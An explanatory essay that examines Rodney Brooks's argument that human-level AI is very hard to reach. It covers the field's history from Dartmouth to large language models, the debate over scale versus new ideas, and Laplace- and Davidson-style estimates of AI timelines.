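# Why human-level intelligence has been so hard for AI research to reach

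## The goal of human-level intelligence and how to ask why it is unmet

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as use language, recognize things, plan and learn. Most of its founders wanted human-level intelligence, not just useful tools. Human-level intelligence is the ability to do the range of things people can do, about as well as people do them. Since the 2000s many researchers have called this goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several rival definitions.

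The field takes its name from a summer workshop held at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten men. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they hoped to make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement within the summer. The workshop consisted of about eight weeks of discussion, with three to eight people present on a typical day. That year, two of the visitors, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, worked with Cliff Shaw to complete the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Judith Hertog wrote in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*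 in 2026 that the world had only a few hundred computers at the time, and that their combined power was a fraction of one smartphone's.

People often remark that AI has failed for six decades to reach its goal of human-level intelligence. The version of that remark considered here comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), he counted 62 years of work by thousands of people and concluded that the goal is very hard. It has now been seventy years, and the last eight matter a good deal because the chatbots that most people now think of as AI came into use during them.

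### Four approaches

In a companion essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks sorted the field's work into four approaches, and he admitted to some lack of humility in including his own.

Symbolic AI, which he dates from the Dartmouth workshop, consists of programs that reason by applying rules to symbols written by people. Given that every cat is a mammal and that Fluffy is a cat, such a program will conclude that Fluffy is a mammal. It would draw the same conclusion if a programmer replaced "cat" with "g0537" and "mammal" with "g0083", because it only checks whether symbols match. Something has to connect the symbols to the world, and in practice the human users do it. MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed blood infections, had this limit. According to *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), it did better than medical students and practicing doctors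 as long as its users kept to its narrow subject. Its concepts included bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, death or the passing of time.

A neural network is a program of many simple connected units, very loosely modeled on what biologists knew about brain cells in the 1940s. Each unit multiplies its input numbers x₁, x₂, … by connection strengths, or weights, w₁, w₂, …, adds up the results, and converts the sum s into a number between zero and one, often with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the inputs to a network are the brightness of each patch of a photograph, one output unit can stand for "cat", with a value close to one if the picture has a cat in it and close to zero if not. The weights come from training rather than being written by hand. A program shows the network labeled pictures, measures the error, and slightly changes every weight in the direction that would have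 made the error smaller. A method called backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, calculates how much each weight in each layer contributed to the error. Researchers have dropped neural networks and taken them up again several times. The latest revival, deep learning, dates from 2006 and takes its name from the number of layers.

Traditional robotics tried to ground symbols by giving programs cameras and motors. The robot builds a geometric model of its surroundings, plans a sequence of moves, and carries it out. Shakey, built at the research institute SRI around 1970, worked in a room of large painted blocks under controlled lighting. The Cart, which Hans Moravec ran outdoors at Stanford in 1979, needed about fifteen minutes to travel one meter, and shadows that moved in the meantime confused it. This work did produce a way to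 correct the errors that build up in a robot's map. When the robot recognizes a landmark it has passed before, it can work backward and fix them. Descendants of this technique now help self-driving cars and drones navigate.

Brooks started his own approach, behavior-based robotics, in 1985. He had noticed that insects move around very well with few neurons, and he doubted that evolution had begun by giving them a three-dimensional model of the world. His robots therefore run many simple links from sensing to action in parallel, with rough rules for settling conflicts between them. A later example, the four-legged Cheetah 3 from Sangbae Kim's laboratory at MIT, climbed stairs without cameras because low-level behaviors detected when a leg had gone wrong and corrected it immediately. By Brooks's count in 2018, more than 20 million robots based on the approach had gone into homes. Most were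 vacuum cleaners, and he acknowledged that this was not what people felt they had been promised.

### Large language models and what goes into them

When Brooks drew up his list, most neural networks sorted data into categories. Large language models (LLMs), the systems at the center of the argument in 2026, descend from those networks but do more than sort data. An LLM is a large neural network that first learns to predict text and is then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Given the words "the capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training raises the probability of the one that came next in the original text. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label it, and developers can train on much of what people have put online.

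A model's parameters are its weights and other adjustable numbers, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train or run a system. A common rule of thumb is that training an LLM takes six operations per parameter for each piece of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations by this rule.

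After this first stage, called pre-training, developers turn to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results instead of showing it examples of right answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker tests each attempt (for example, whether a program runs or a proof holds), and an update to the model makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Where no automatic check exists, the reward can come from human judgments of the answers. Reinforcement learning grew out of early game-playing programs.

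### Missing scale or a missing idea

One explanation for why AI research has not reached human-level intelligence is that the known methods are sufficient and have lacked only scale, meaning computing, data and parameters. The other is that the field lacks some principle or method that nobody has yet found and that more scale would not supply. The field's founders leaned toward the second view. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too small and slow, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" and blamed their own inability to write the right programs.

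Twenty-one years later McCarthy argued the point with his doctoral student Moravec. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) blamed the field's disappointing progress on computers that were about a million times too weak. He based the figure on human vision, which he estimated applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a whole image of a million points. The PDP-10, the Stanford laboratory's mainframe, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image that size, which made it 1.6 million times slower. Moravec wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," and compared AI to aviation, where designers had struggled with weak engines and refined their wings only after they had something that flew.

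In *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that existing ideas would be enough, even with a billion times the computing power, though he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. By Moravec's own figures, the PDP-10 could completely process one image in 160,000 seconds (under two days), and Moravec had already used several times that much machine time. McCarthy argued that if only computing power were missing, Moravec should have been able to show machine vision working in slow motion.

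This test works well when someone has the program and lacks only speed, but it is much weaker for systems that learn. At about a million instructions a second, a PDP-10 would need close to 200 billion years to train the LLM in the example above, even with unlimited memory, so nobody in 1976 could have found out whether such a system would work by running it and waiting. It also counts in Moravec's favor that more computing power would let researchers test rival schemes they could otherwise only argue about, so scale can be a way of finding ideas.

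The two explanations still lead to different expectations about what a thousandfold increase in compute would do. If scale is what has been missing, known methods with that much more compute, and data to match, should get better nearly everywhere, including at tasks where they now fail outright. If an idea is missing, the same increase should improve what already works but leave some particular failures about where they were until somebody finds the idea. After that, much smaller machines should succeed at those tasks too. McCarthy accepted this consequence, and thought in 2007 that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) had also said that neither the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed nor bigger neural nets would bring human-level AI.

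One difficulty is that when a machine matched people only by using a great deal of computation, McCarthy took that as proof that its designers did not understand the task. By that standard, no result obtained by scale could count against the need for new ideas. The question is worth testing only if it is about what machines can do, and the efficiency of their methods is treated separately.

Many real advances combine a new idea with greater scale. The clearest example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies nearly all LLMs. Earlier language networks processed a passage one word at a time, with each step depending on the one before. A transformer processes every position in a training passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. This new design made it practical to use more computing power and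 data. Backpropagation has a similar history, since it was well known for two decades before there was enough computing power and data to show what it could do in deep networks.

Even the firmest believers in scale leave room for ideas of this kind. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written up in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute". In his account only about seven things matter. Four are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The other three, which people had to invent, are an objective that keeps working as the system grows and two techniques for keeping the arithmetic stable. The disagreement is therefore over whether progress requires more engineering of this sort or something closer to the "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" that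 McCarthy used to joke were needed, as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Pre-training has public scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its training data, but Patel said that no such law was publicly known for reinforcement learning.

### Three ways for the goal to be unmet

People who disagree about whether AI has reached human level often mean different things by "human level." The narrowest version of the goal covers thinking work, roughly whatever a person can do through a keyboard and a screen, such as proving a theorem, writing software or preparing a tax return. A wider version covers all work, including cooking, nursing and mending a roof. This distinction is older than the term "artificial intelligence." In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine that fully imitated a person, but he judged the sensors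 and motors of his day too poor and proposed starting with games and cryptography.

Another version of the goal concerns how a machine acquires its abilities. People learn a new card game in a few rounds and a new job in some months, and they keep what they learned before. Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and continual learning for learning from experience after deployment without losing earlier knowledge. A machine could do every existing job well after practicing on a million times more examples than any person sees and still not meet this version of the goal, and its shortfall would show whenever the work changed. In his 2004 slides, McCarthy similarly said that a human-level system must not depend on a person to revise its concepts when it meets new problems.

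Success on one version of the goal is poor evidence about the others. McCarthy observed in 2007 that programs had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers but lacked some that two-year-olds have. Scale might likewise be enough for mathematics but not for housework, for which nobody has collected data comparable to the text that LLMs train on.

For the workshop's seventieth anniversary, Dartmouth scheduled a conference called *"What Must Remain Human?"* for October 29–31, 2026. Its theme was what people must do in the presence of AI, rather than what AI can do. That change of subject fits intellectual work best. As of December 2026, AI systems prove famous theorems and write large programs with little help, but robots cannot yet look after an ordinary house. LLMs still acquire most of their knowledge in training, from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they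 retain little from the work they do afterward.

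## Rodney Brooks's argument that the goal is very hard

Brooks's 2018 essay on the origins of AI began as a footnote to a longer piece and outgrew it. He wanted to correct journalists who took the new name AGI to mean that a serious push for human-level intelligence had only just begun, and who therefore expected sudden progress. Brooks replied that the push was as old as the field. Spelled out, his argument has four steps:

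1. Nearly everyone who has done AI research since 1956 ultimately wanted to produce human-level intelligence.
2. Thousands of able people have worked hard at it for 62 years.
3. Nothing they have built comes close.
4. So the goal is very hard.

The first step allows for projects that look modest. For decades the field's main test bed was the "blocks world," a tabletop of toy blocks, often simulated, where programs planned moves and interpreted line drawings. Researchers used blocks because the tools they had were good enough to make progress there on problems they thought mattered for general intelligence.

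In the second step, Brooks rules out laziness and lack of talent as explanations. He estimated that AI research since 1956 had taken a million person-years. Turing had estimated in 1950 that sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, so the field had already put in more than 300 times the work Turing expected. Thousands of people had worked on computer vision alone for decades, and one of its half-dozen main journals had published 2,080 articles.

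Brooks based the third step partly on his own disappointments. In the late 1980s and early 1990s he took part in two breakaway fields, artificial life and the simulation of animal behavior. Both attracted hundreds of researchers, and neither reached its early goals. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, yet in 2018 nobody could simulate how those neurons produce much of its behavior. The comparison is imperfect, since a machine might be intelligent without imitating any animal, but it shows that a large community can fail for a long time to simulate something that looks far smaller than a human mind.

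One reader of the essay objected that researchers had spent decades on methods that were never going to work, such as modeling language with grammars, and that the fair question was what AI would look like after 62 years of neural networks. Brooks answered that the whole field had once wrongly decided backpropagation was a dead end. He said grammars might come back too, and that AI would not be so hard if people could tell in advance which methods would work. This is a reasonable reply, but it weakens his argument. If experts can dismiss a good method for years, then the long run of failure may partly result from the field's poor choice of methods, and that could change quickly once it chooses better.

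Another reader thought the pace of recent progress made the past a poor guide. Brooks replied that human-level AI has always looked close to people entering the field, who have always argued that this time is different. He compared deep learning to Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869, which may have made people feel much nearer to turning lead into gold.

### Slow sciences and the guess of hundreds of years

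Brooks guessed that reaching human-level intelligence would take "hundreds of years," after first suggesting a hundred or more and then wondering about two hundred or five hundred. He supported the guess with other problems that had taken a long time. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. People had been saying for more than sixty years that controlled nuclear fusion was forty years away. Chemistry took millennia to develop, despite the financial appeal of making gold. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. It requires no engineering, "just thinking," but it had stood for 47 years in 2018 and is still open.

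He chose these cases because they were slow, so they show that some problems take a century, but not that human-level AI is one of them. But his own essays also include heavier-than-air flight, which Lord Kelvin and others declared impossible less than a decade before the Wright brothers flew. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks argued that the early aviators had been missing one thing, control of the aircraft in the air, whereas AI was missing at least a hundred. Moravec had used the same history to argue that engine power came first. Both accounts are partly right, because the Wrights had better engines than their predecessors as well as a new way to steer.

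Gravitational waves are the most informative of his examples because a missing idea accounts for only about half of the wait to detect them. After 51 years, Rainer Weiss sketched the method that eventually succeeded. Making it work took another 48 years, although lasers and computers were already in wide use when he sketched it.

Brooks used flight as an analogy again in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in 2020. He compared deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible, and expected it to transform the world as airplanes did. He compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which better airplanes will never do because it takes a rocket, which works on different principles. In the analogy, nobody knows how strong gravity is either. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical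 rockets probably could not put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago nobody could have worked out whether such rockets would reach the Moon, and Brooks thought AI researchers were equally unable to estimate the difficulty of their own goal. He also admitted that he held this belief before he found the analogy. The analogy explains his view well but adds no evidence for it, and if nobody can estimate the difficulty, a forecast of "hundreds of years" is as much a guess as "twenty."

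Brooks also considered whether humans might lack the intelligence to build their own equal. People would be amazed if dolphins designed and built a robot dolphin, because they assume dolphins are not clever enough, and humans may likewise not be clever enough to build an artificial human. Brooks inclined toward the simpler view that the task is just very hard. The dolphin comparison also assumes that builders must understand what they build, which need not be true. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and people train neural networks without knowing what the finished weights will be.

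To show how far off he thought the goal was, Brooks rated the four approaches to AI from one to three on several abilities, including combining parts into a whole, handling space, coping with ambiguity, and thinking. Each approach totaled eight or nine points. He gave a human child 600, far more than the scale allowed. Brooks (2018) called his scoring a joke in a lecture at Oxford that November, and the 600 has no value as a measurement. But he was serious about the gap and spent two more essays describing it.

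### What machines could not do in 2018

Brooks thought that people overrate AI because they confuse performance with competence. Performance is doing well on one task, and competence is the general ability we would infer if a person did that well. In 2014 a Google program captioned a photograph "A group of young people playing a game of Frisbee." A person who could write that caption would also know roughly how far people can throw a Frisbee and whether they can eat one. The program had learned to turn patterns of pixels into strings of words, and had none of this other knowledge.

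In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks recalled that a program by James Slagle had outperformed MIT students on a freshman calculus exam in 1961. The program was no closer to earning an MIT degree than any other program of its day, and in 2018 Brooks was "supremely confident" that no AI would meet the requirements for one within fifty years.

He therefore proposed to judge machines by whole jobs. In one, a robot would care for an aging person at home for ten or twenty years, lifting them out of bed, following their speech as it deteriorated, and deciding when to keep a secret from their children. In the other, a planner with no body would design a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one. From these jobs he drew seven capabilities that AI lacked. He said he could have picked many others, and that the list became more speculative as it went on.

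- **Perception.** A few pieces of tape on a stop sign led one driving system to read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. A person would have noticed that the sign was red. But the light that reaches a camera from a red object varies with the lighting, and human vision corrects for shadows and for the color a thing ought to be. Brooks guessed that people use about a hundred tricks like this one.
- **Manipulation.** The robot hand that his company sold in 2017 had the same basic design as the one he programmed at Stanford in 1977, with two parallel fingers that slide together. Warehouse robots could bring shelves of goods to a packing station, but a person still had to pick out each item and box it.
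- **Reading a book.** Authors leave out whatever they expect readers to know already, for instance that Prince William is taller than his baby son. A machine would need the same common sense to fill the gaps.
- **Diagnosis and repair.** Brooks knew of no robot that would realize the roof had blown off the house it was in. Robots had assembled flat-pack furniture in demonstrations, but only after graduate students had unpacked the parts and spent months on preparation.
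- **Relating behavior to maps.** A care robot would have to find its way if GPS failed, and the ward planner would have to imagine how patients and staff might move through rooms that did not exist yet. Brooks considered this the nearest of the seven.
- **Writing or debugging a program.** He took a few lines of code that reverse a list, removed all the meaningful names, and sent them to two colleagues. One worked out what the code did, and the other got as far as guessing that it moved along a list. Brooks was certain that no AI system could understand the code even with the names restored, because every programmer would already be using it.
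- **Bonding with people.** His student Cynthia Breazeal had built Kismet, a robot head that responded to tone of voice without understanding a word. A visitor who did not know this took turns "talking" with it and showed it his watch. Whether people and robots could have real empathy for each other was an open question.

*Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* sets out four of Brooks's nearer goals for machines, which are the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. A two-year-old who has seen one drawing of a giraffe will recognize a live one, and can judge whether a rock would do as a chair. A four-year-old follows a conversation among several people, including the unfinished sentences. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces and pick up a cat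 safely. An eight-year-old understands that someone who left the room before a toy was moved will look for it in the old place.

Brooks refused to attach tests to these goals because he expected researchers to train for the tests without achieving the competence. Slagle's program shows why this worried him. He wanted well-informed people to judge a system after long acquaintance with both it and children of the relevant age. But informed people can disagree, and without an agreed measure, a skeptic can always find the competence lacking. Brooks thought that even success on all four goals would cover only a small part of the distance to human-level intelligence.

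### The four explanations of 2001

These lists describe what was missing but not why. Brooks had addressed that question much earlier, in his 2001 *Nature* essay *The relationship between matter and life*. He wrote that scientists could accurately simulate fluids, planets and nuclear explosions, but their models of living things, including intelligent ones, never worked as well as the real thing. He offered four possible reasons.

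The models might have a few wrong parameters, such as three layers of artificial neurons where five would do better. They might have the right parts but too few of them to reach some threshold of complexity. Computers might still be too slow. Or the models might lack something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined. Only this last explanation requires a fundamentally new idea. If any of the others is right, progress should be rapid once somebody fixes the fault.

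Brooks thought the first two unlikely. If better parameters were enough, somebody should have stumbled on them by then, and it would be odd for a shortage of parts to explain failures across so many aspects of biology. He took computing power more seriously because in chess, more speed had made an old method feel like a new one. The essential ideas behind IBM's Deep Blue were in place in a 1965 program that examined a few thousand moves a second. Deep Blue examined 200 million a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It did no strategic planning, yet Kasparov said it played "as though it had a plan."

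Brooks gave the most space to the fourth explanation. A simulation of falling balls that leaves out mass will be correct until the balls collide, and biology might be missing a similar quantity. The missing piece could be new physics, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher David Chalmers had each proposed for consciousness, or new mathematics. As a model for such mathematics, Brooks used the concept of computation. Scientists who had never heard of it could probe a working computer for years without understanding what it did, although a good mathematician of the 1890s could have learned the whole theory in a few days. In an interview four years earlier, in *The Deep Question*, Brooks (1997) had described the missing piece as a framework that needed no new physics or chemistry, and had conceded that the hope might be "wishful thinking."

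Progress over the next two decades counted against his ranking. According to Brooks in 2018, the networks of the deep learning revival had the same structure as those of thirty years before, but as many as twelve layers instead of two or three. He had earlier used the number of layers as an example of an unlikely fix. Researchers had not found this fix sooner because deeper networks did not learn well until there were much faster computers, a different formula inside each unit, and a way to train the layers in stages. The first and third explanations were therefore both partly right, because the improvement depended on both. In 2001 Brooks had hoped that a new principle would lead to good general object recognition. Deep learning brought what he later called "fantastic advances" in labeling images without any such principle, though he denied that it had solved vision.

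Go partly supports his argument. He had predicted that even a computer with the processing power of a human brain would not play Go well by brute-force search alone. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did need learning as well as search. But reinforcement learning was an old idea. In 1961, the computer scientist Donald Michie had demonstrated it with a device made of matchboxes and colored beads that learned to play tic-tac-toe.

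### What sixty-two years without success can show

The 2018 argument moves from a record of failure to a claim about difficulty. The simplest way to check that move is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a different question, how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the outset that every value of that chance from zero to one is equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the next attempt also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability that the next m attempts all fail is then

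(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1).

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success within m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1). With n = 62 and m = 50, it is 50/113, or 44 percent. The chance reaches one half after 63 years, in 2081. The chance of failure throughout the next two hundred years is still 24 percent, so Brooks's guess is possible under this rule but not favored.

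Laplace's rule has an obvious fault, which Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair. Before any failures it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year, which not even the Dartmouth proposal promised. Davidson, who wrote the report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, let the first-year chance take a lower value, 1/X. He chose it by considering other ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had tried to build, and favored values between 1/100 and 1/1,000, with 1/300 in the middle. With his preferred setting for how quickly to learn from failure, the formula becomes m/(n + m + X − 1). Applied to Brooks's 62 years, it gives these results:

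| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of success in the 50 years after 2018 | Wait for even odds, from 1956 | Wait for even odds, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 44% | 1 year | 63 years |
| 1/100 | 24% | 99 years | 161 years |
| 1/300 | 12% | 299 years | 361 years |
| 1/1,000 | 5% | 999 years | 1,061 years |

The lower rows produce waits of "hundreds of years," but someone who started from 1/300 already expected to wait about three centuries in 1956, before any attempts had failed. Sixty-two years of failure added only 62 years to that expected wait. In this model, most of the pessimism must come from a prior belief that the problem is extremely hard, and the historical record adds little. Davidson reached the same conclusion about his own forecasts. He found that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 percent must have expected from the beginning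 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

A calendar year is also a strange unit of effort, since the field did far more work in 2018 than in 1958. Davidson tried instead defining an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in either the total work done by researchers or the compute used to develop the largest AI systems. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent when he counted researchers' work and 15 percent when he counted compute.

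Measuring attempts by growth in compute gives the highest probability of success because compute was growing so fast. Suppose, for illustration, that compute doubled every two years for 62 years and then began to double every six months. It would double 31 times in the first period and 32 times in the next 16 years. If each doubling is an attempt, Laplace's rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in those 16 years. If each year is an attempt, it gives 20 percent. The history of failure is the same in both cases, but counting doublings puts more attempts in the next 16 years than in the previous 62. If compute stopped growing, counting doublings would no longer give a higher probability.

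Brooks's own history offers some support for counting doublings of computing power rather than years. In 2001 he pointed out that from about 1975 until the early 1990s, faster chips mostly went into giving each researcher a personal computer instead of a share of a mainframe. The price fell a thousandfold, but the power available to one scientist hardly changed. If compute is what matters, those years were a much weaker test than their number suggests. But counting doublings assumes that more computing brings success closer, which is the point in dispute. Brooks argued against relying on scale in his 2019 essay *A Better Lesson* and would not accept that assumption.

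A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's framework, called the framework useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose odds could be used to estimate those of later trials. Davidson agreed that research is not literally a series of independent attempts, but argued that the formula is still a sensible way to assign probabilities to how much effort AGI might need. His combined estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. The remaining 80 percent chance of no AGI this century is not far from what Brooks believed. Davidson meant these numbers as a starting point for someone isolated since 1956 who had learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI did not yet exist.

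Brooks has a good reply, because he knew much more than that. In his third step he claims that nothing had come close, which is stronger than claiming that nobody had succeeded. The time researchers have spent without succeeding is weak evidence of how much work remains, but Brooks also had his own assessment of what remained, based on the seven capabilities and the hundred missing things. Davidson considered a version of his model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, and it gave similar odds for 2036. It did so only because it assumed nothing about how many of those achievements researchers had already completed, whereas Brooks thought they had completed very few.

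Even if a hundred things are missing, that number alone doesn't determine when AI will reach human-level intelligence. In an August 2026 essay on the pace of technology, Brooks wrote that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. A hundred ideas would take a thousand years or more if they had to come one after another, but perhaps only twenty if different groups could work on them all at once. A single method might also supply many of them, as deep learning did for recognizing speech and labeling pictures. The estimate of "hundreds of years" depends on the missing pieces being both numerous and largely separate, and Brooks asserted that they are numerous more clearly than he argued that they are separate.

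### Steam power and the November 2026 essay

In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, published on November 8, 2026, Brooks now wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning were having "tremendous success after success," and he compared them to steam power. Steam engines were first used in 1712 to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a separate condenser made them efficient enough to run factories. Steamboats and locomotives followed, then profitable ocean crossings around 1838, and in 1884 the turbine, which still generates much of the world's electricity. Steam kept solving new problems for almost two hundred years, but this stopped around 1900. It lost the competition to power automobiles and was never the right technology for airplanes or rockets.

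Brooks argued that current machine learning may reach its limits as steam power did, and that researchers should start on its successors now because new technologies take decades of sustained work. This is more modest than his 2018 claim that AI was not at any sudden inflection point, and easier to accept, since nearly every technology eventually gives way to another. But steam transformed the world several times before it reached its limits, and the analogy doesn't show whether neural networks will reach theirs before or after human-level intelligence. Brooks wrote "We do not know" about how far the current methods can go. Engineers can explain why steam engines were too heavy for practical airplanes, but nobody, including Brooks, has offered a comparable explanation of where neural networks must stop.

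## What AI researchers have said they were aiming for, 1950 to 2026

Brooks's argument starts with the claim that nearly everyone in AI research ultimately wanted to achieve human-level intelligence. If that is wrong, the field's failure to reach it in sixty-two years may only mean that few people were trying. The field's founding papers, funding disputes and members' complaints give a fair idea of who was trying and when.

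### What the founders wrote

Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* had almost no readers at first. Sir Charles Darwin, his superior at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, disapproved of it, and it stayed unpublished until 1970. Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, reached more readers. It replaced the question "Can machines think?", which Turing considered too vague to discuss, with a game now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and has to decide which is the person. Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. As starting points, he recommended trying both chess and giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English.

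In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues did not define intelligence or mention a human level. They started from the conjecture that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, and listed seven problems to work on: how to program computers to do any job a machine can do, how to make them use language, how networks of artificial neurons could form concepts, how to measure the difficulty of a calculation, and how machines could improve themselves, form abstractions and be creative. They guessed that creative thinking might be orderly thinking plus some well-guided randomness. The breadth of the list, together with the conjecture, suggests that they were aiming for more than useful tools. They also believed that the main obstacle was a lack of programs, not of machine capacity, which gave them a reason to begin with small problems on small computers.

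Newell and Simon added four pages to the proposal in March 1956, on chess, theorem proving and learning. In 1959, with Shaw, they described the General Problem Solver, a program that compared the current state of a problem with the desired one, picked out a difference between them, and looked for a step that would reduce it. It could solve logic problems and puzzles once somebody had put them into a suitable form. By 1976 Newell and Simon claimed that a system for manipulating symbols has everything necessary for general intelligent action, meaning action with the same scope as a human's. Minsky had given a less demanding definition of AI in 1968, calling it the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, which a chess program would satisfy.

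### How the working goal narrowed

Researchers took on narrower problems partly because of their equipment. A vision researcher in the early 1960s had to photograph a scene on film, attach a print to a rotating drum, and measure the brightness of one spot at a time. Games, calculus and logic were much easier to work on because a person could type the problem in. In 1963 Larry Roberts at MIT showed that a program could recover the edges of wooden blocks from a carefully lit photograph. According to Brooks, other researchers took this as permission to skip perception and give their programs a ready-made description of the blocks. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could carry out typed orders to move blocks and explain why it had moved them, but only on a simulated tabletop whose objects were all already in its memory.

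Brooks says the researchers who worked on blocks-world problems did not think human-level intelligence was one breakthrough away. But two of their leaders, Simon and Minsky, predicted in the 1960s that machines would match people within about a generation. Funders noticed when progress fell behind these predictions.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he thought attempts to connect them through general-purpose robots had failed. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion sequences to examine, and every further step multiplies that number by ten, so methods that worked on a few blocks would fail in a real room. After the report, British AI research shrank to a few universities. In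 the United States, Congress had already told the Defense Department in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, and the department's research agency moved money from open-ended AI work to specific projects.

McCarthy debated Lighthill on television that year. Lighthill had described the combinatorial explosion as a problem that no realistic amount of computing could overcome. A reader of Brooks's essay quoted part of McCarthy's answer, that general-purpose robots were "in even worse shape than you think," because researchers had not managed even to write down, in a general formal way, what the world is like. McCarthy said this lack of knowledge, not the combinatorial explosion, was what limited the programs, since those that tried to reason with common sense used relatively little computer time.

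Expert systems, the commercial success of the 1980s, avoided the need for common sense by staying within one specialty. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. One program, XCON, chose the components for each computer that Digital Equipment Corporation sold, and by the mid-1980s the company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1984, McCarthy illustrated the drawback of expert systems with MYCIN, a medical program. When a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. That would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of the diarrhea by then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhea as well. The market for expert systems collapsed toward the end of the decade.

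By then AI had split into planning, vision, speech, language, robotics and many other specialties. Each had more new papers than an outsider could follow, and many set up their own conferences so that people who knew the history of a problem could review the work on it. Increasingly, they also had their own scores for measuring progress. Speech researchers competed to reduce the share of words their programs got wrong, and vision researchers competed to reduce the share of photographs theirs mislabeled. Researchers could easily show funders progress on these scores, and a group could improve its score for years without asking whether its program brought general intelligence any closer.

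### Protests from inside the field

Newell had objected to this way of working in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973). He was criticizing experimental psychology. He listed about sixty phenomena that psychologists had studied and some two dozen either-or questions they had asked about them, such as whether people search their memories one item at a time or all at once. He doubted that another thirty years of such questions would produce an account of the mind. One remedy he proposed was to build a single program that could do many tasks, such as all the parts of a standard intelligence test. His criticism also applied to AI researchers, who were building a separate program for each task.

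Minsky told an audience in Boston in 2003 that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s," and complained that graduate students were wasting years soldering and repairing robots instead of making them smarter. Brooks, who had built his career on such robots, was then directing the MIT laboratory that Minsky had co-founded. McCarthy kept to the original goal in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a 1996 lecture published in 2007. He admitted that many people would find the list of remaining tasks dismayingly long.

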